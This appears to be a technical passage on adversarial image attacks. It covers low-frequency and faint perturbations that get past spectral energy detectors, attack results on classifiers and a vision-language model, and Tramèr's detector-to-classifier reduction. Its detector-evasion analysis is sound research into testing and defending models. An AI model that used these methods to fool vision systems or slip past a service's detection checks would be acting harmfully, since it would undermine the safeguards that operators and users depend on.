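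Shrinking an image also weakens the evidence. If a service halves the width by averaging each 2 × 2 block, independent changes of ±ε partly cancel and keep only a quarter of their energy per pixel. In a photograph whose power follows 1/f², detail is about equally strong at each scale, so the smaller picture has nearly as much fine detail per pixel as the original. Halving the width therefore weakens the perturbation relative to the photograph about as much as halving ε from 8/255 to 4/255. In Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet test, that reduction in ε raised both the missed attacks and the implied false alarms.

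## Perturbations with little high-frequency energy

Compressing or shrinking an attacked image can remove its high-frequency noise, but some perturbations contain little of it. To raise the loss, a perturbation has to align with the input gradient, and a smooth pattern can do so if the network is sensitive to gradual changes across the image. An attacker who uses only low frequencies gives up part of the possible gain in loss, and how much this weakens the attack depends on the model.

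### Smooth attacks on the defences of 2017

By 2019, several groups had reported that smooth perturbations worked well, but it was unclear whether this was because low frequencies were especially damaging or because the attacks had fewer coefficients to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated these explanations by restricting attacks on ImageNet classifiers to one of four equal-sized sets of DCT coefficients: the lowest, the middle, the highest or a random selection. In one version, each set contained 128² of the 299² coefficients in each colour channel, or 18.3%.

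They ran a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label. They attacked a standard network called NASNet, an adversarially trained network, and the four best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition. Each of these defences altered the image, for example with a trained denoiser or a median filter, before passing it to the adversarially trained network.

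Perturbations restricted to low frequencies worked better than those restricted to any of the other three sets throughout, so the smaller search space did not explain their success. The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted one against NASNet but better against most of the defended networks. Its advantage was large against the competition defences when the attacker had access to the network behind them, and the winning denoiser gave no protection against it. Low-frequency perturbations that Sharma and colleagues made on other, adversarially trained networks fooled the defended classifiers about as easily as they fooled NASNet.

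The low-frequency attack worked about equally well on standard and adversarially trained networks, whereas the unrestricted attack was much less effective on the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had therefore reduced the networks' weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues left open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training had included too few smooth perturbations.

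The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, where they attacked an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The table gives success rates for an attacker with full access to the network and for one who made the perturbations on a different adversarially trained network.

| Lowest DCT coefficients used | Share of all coefficients | Success, full access | Success, made on another network |
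|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

The network misclassified 12.9% of clean images, and the success rates appear to include these errors, since 54.6% is close to the error rate that Mądry and colleagues measured under PGD. Even so, perturbing only the 16 lowest-frequency patterns in each channel was enough to double the error rate. Sharma and colleagues concluded that smooth attacks have a special advantage only on large images, because small ones lack a rich spectrum. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the networks were also trained differently. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD perturbations computed against itself, while the ImageNet network was trained partly on perturbations computed against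 other networks.

The smooth perturbations were also easier to see. At 16/255, those using 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer were visible, although the subject of the photograph remained recognisable. A pixel budget doesn't capture this difference because it limits how much each pixel changes, regardless of the pattern the changes form.

### Evidence from current models

Newer models can also be vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions.

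| Frequencies the attack could use | Attack success | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The results for the low and high bands differ by 13 questions out of 400, which is within sampling error. The published energy profiles confirm that the two restricted attacks occupied different parts of the spectrum. However, random noise alone changed about half of this model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or spread over the whole spectrum. PGD changed many more, but a model less sensitive to noise might show a larger difference between the bands.

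Unrestricted attacks may also produce perturbations with less high-frequency energy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ PGD perturbations had less high-frequency content for a standard ImageNet transformer than for the standard CIFAR-10 model, though they still had more middle-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained transformer. The researchers rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison reflects the spectra's shapes, not the amount of noise. Chen and colleagues found that the low and medium frequencies of FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack perturbations harm transformers, as those of PGD perturbations do.

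In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that FGSM and PGD mainly alter the upper parts of low-frequency bands. They used wavelet filters to split each image repeatedly into low- and high-frequency halves, then measured how similar the clean and attacked versions were in each of the eight final bands. But similarity can be low because the photograph has little energy in a band, even if the perturbation has little there too. The band labels are also misleading because, in the standard procedure, keeping every second value after a high-pass filter reverses the order of the frequencies. The "low" half of a high band therefore contains the highest frequencies, and one of the two most altered bands lies between 75% and 87.5% of the maximum frequency.

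The clearest case of a perturbation with little high-frequency energy comes from *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026), which uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The attack changes the code instead of adjusting pixels directly, and the decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes in the picture.

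Shaar and colleagues averaged the spectra of 100 perturbations, each computed by subtracting the original picture from the attacked one. Power was concentrated near frequency zero and fell off more steeply than for any of the pixel-based attacks they compared. Perturbations made with a ResNet-50 fooled nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best pixel-based attack.

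These perturbations were not small, though. The nominal budget was 16/255, but the method penalised larger changes to pixel values without ruling them out. The published peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, was 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. If every change had stayed within 16/255, the ratio would have been at least 24.0. Eight viewers judged 19% of the attacked pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones.

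By the same measure, encoding and decoding a clean image with the autoencoder produced about 40% as much squared change as the attack did, so the published spectra combine the effect of the attack with ordinary reconstruction error. The total energy of the change was about three times that of the best pixel-based attack, so a steeper spectrum means a smaller share of high frequencies but not necessarily less high-frequency energy.

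### What an energy test can miss

Corbino's score T, the ratio of difference energy to energy, shows why both the roughness and the size of a perturbation matter. Suppose a perturbation has a ratio of its own, T_δ, is uncorrelated with the photograph and adds a fraction r to its energy. The score then changes by

T′ − T = r · (T_δ − T) / (1 + r)

The score barely changes if the perturbation is about as smooth as the photograph or if r is very small. A perturbation smoother than the photograph lowers the score.

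The next table applies the formula to Corbino's peppers image. It assumes that each perturbation has 1.8% as much energy as the photograph, the same as the FGSM perturbation of that image, and that this energy is spread evenly over a block of low DCT frequencies. The blocks cover the same fractions of the frequency range as those in Sharma and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

| Part of the frequency range used along each axis | T_δ | Peppers score, relative to clean |
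|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 4.1 |
| Lowest 43% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Lowest 21% | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Lowest 11% | 0.07 | 1.04 |

The last three scores are probably too high for a perturbation with the same per-pixel limit. A smooth pattern has to pass gradually from +ε to −ε, so it can't keep every pixel at the limit and has less energy than a full sign pattern.

Very faint perturbations are just as hard for T to detect, even when they are rough. If the photograph has a root-mean-square grey value of 0.4, a full sign pattern of 1/255 adds about 0.01% to its energy and raises the peppers score by less than 2%. Yet attacks of that size fooled Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet network almost every time. Minimum-norm attacks, which SpectralDefense detected little better than chance from the image alone, also add very little energy.

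A trained detector might do better than T on the smooth perturbations. In an idealised photograph with a contrast of 0.4, the perturbation in the last row of the table would roughly double the photograph's power at the upper edge of the block. A detector trained to compare neighbouring frequency bands could detect that step, which would be missed by one that only measures extra power at the highest frequencies. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Shaar and colleagues tested a spectral detector, so how well one would work on their images is unknown.

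### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Detectors have often failed against detector-aware attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) showed how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, which gives a theoretical reason to expect these failures.

In his setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂ and returns the detector's label if it accepts x̂. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

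The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that image can be:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Here d is the distance between two images. Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector accepts it, its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

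The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject an input x̂ whenever the classifier assigns a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to reach an x̂ that the classifier mislabels, the classifier still labels the point halfway between them correctly, so the detector rejects x̂. This detector may also reject clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

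The constructed classifier would be impractical, because for a 224×224 colour image it would have to search over 150,528 pixel values for an image that a neural network accepts, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation, and argues that an inefficient but highly robust classifier would still be a breakthrough. If someone found a way to make classifiers robust by using more computation when classifying an image, this part of the argument would no longer be convincing.

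He applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%. Such a gap is a reason to suspect that the test attacks were too weak, though it doesn't prove the detection result wrong.

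Defences with a mathematical guarantee closely fit the predicted factor of two, and their guarantees don't depend on the choice of test attacks. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Does the reduction apply to spectral detectors?

Tramèr estimates a detector's claimed robust accuracy by subtracting its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For SpectralDefense on CIFAR-10 PGD images, that gives

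100% − 6.2% − 6.7% − 16.7% ≈ 70%

at a budget of 0.03. The reduction would turn this into a classifier with 70% accuracy at 0.015. Tramèr puts the best known classifier of the time at about 79% for 4/255, a slightly larger budget, so the implied result is not suspiciously good. But the 70% describes only one attack at one strength, and passing this check doesn't make the detector robust.

Spectral detectors can fail the definition of robustness even when the attack isn't designed to evade them, because robustness at 8/255 also covers every smaller perturbation. On ImageNet, Lorenz and colleagues' image-based detector caught nearly all AutoAttack images at 8/255 but missed 43.7% at 1/255. By this definition it was not robust at 8/255, so the reduction can't turn it into a robust classifier.

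The theorem doesn't rule out spectral detection, because it doesn't apply to detection rates on a fixed set of attacks. But anyone who claims that a detector is robust to all perturbations within a budget is also claiming that a classifier can be robust at half that budget, if computing time is ignored.

### The case for a cheap partial test

Tramèr objects to researchers who test a detector on a few fixed attacks and then call it robust against all attacks. A service can make the narrower claim that its detector catches many attacks whose makers didn't account for it. The fixed-attack results can still be useful to a service that doesn't want to change its classifier and wants a first filter that takes little compute.

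Such a test may also make attacks harder, because the attacker has to use fainter or smoother perturbations. Fainter ones often fail on CIFAR-10, and smooth ones can be visible. But faint attacks still work on ImageNet, and using only low frequencies made little difference against the vision-language model.

The benefit therefore depends on how many attackers adapt, which none of these experiments measure. That number may grow once people know a service uses the test. The service can't estimate it from its alarms, because a successful adapted attack doesn't raise one. A fall in alarms could mean fewer attacks, or more attacks evading the test.

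Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool, so an attacker may need a larger perturbation, which is easier to detect. But it also shifts perturbations towards low frequencies, where T is least sensitive. An operator who combines the test with adversarial training would therefore have to measure the detection rate again, because the rate measured on a standard model may be too high or too low.
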